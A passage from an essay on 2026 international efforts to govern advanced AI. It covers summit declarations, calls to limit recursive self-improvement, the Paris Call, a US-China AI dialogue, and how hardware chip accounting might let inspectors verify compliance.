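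The leaders addressed the right problem, but they did not propose a limit on self-improvement or a date for creating the institution. The testing they demanded before deployment could also miss models that a company uses only for its own research. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States or China, where most of the companies that would have to comply are based.

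A week later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked for more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeated UN human rights chief Volker Türk's call for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also warned governments against shielding the companies from liability.

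No one can enforce a limit of this kind until "recursive self-improvement" is defined. If the term includes any use of AI in AI research, companies would have to give up tools that now write most of their code. If it means only a closed loop, every company could say it already complies. A rule that a person must examine each successor before it is used in the research would fall between these definitions, and an auditor could check compliance by questioning that person.

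On 9 November France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and secure. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines or common risk limits. Without these, an inspector would have little to measure compliance against.

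### Washington and Beijing

Even a strict American law would not settle what Chinese developers do. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, American companies could accept some delay without waiting for a treaty. The argument gets weaker as the delay gets longer or the advantage shrinks.

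Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should be "always under human control".

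A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack. But it works only if each government knows what its own companies have done and chooses to report it. Neither government has published a limit on self-improvement that the other could verify.

Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could make verification possible. In principle, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and use tamper-resistant records to confirm what kind of work the chips had done, without seeing the models. The two governments would have to trust the devices and let inspectors in, but they wouldn't need to trust each other's companies.

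Such a system could be useful without being perfect. Suppose inspectors can account for all but 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips. A training run that takes 29 days on the whole site would take about 19 months on the hidden chips, long enough for other evidence to emerge. But post-training and small experiments need far fewer chips, so they would be easier to hide. A ban on using AI for research would be harder still to verify, because the same model can serve customers and design its successor on the same machines. Inspectors would need to know what the model was being asked to do, which is the information that companies and governments most want to keep secret.
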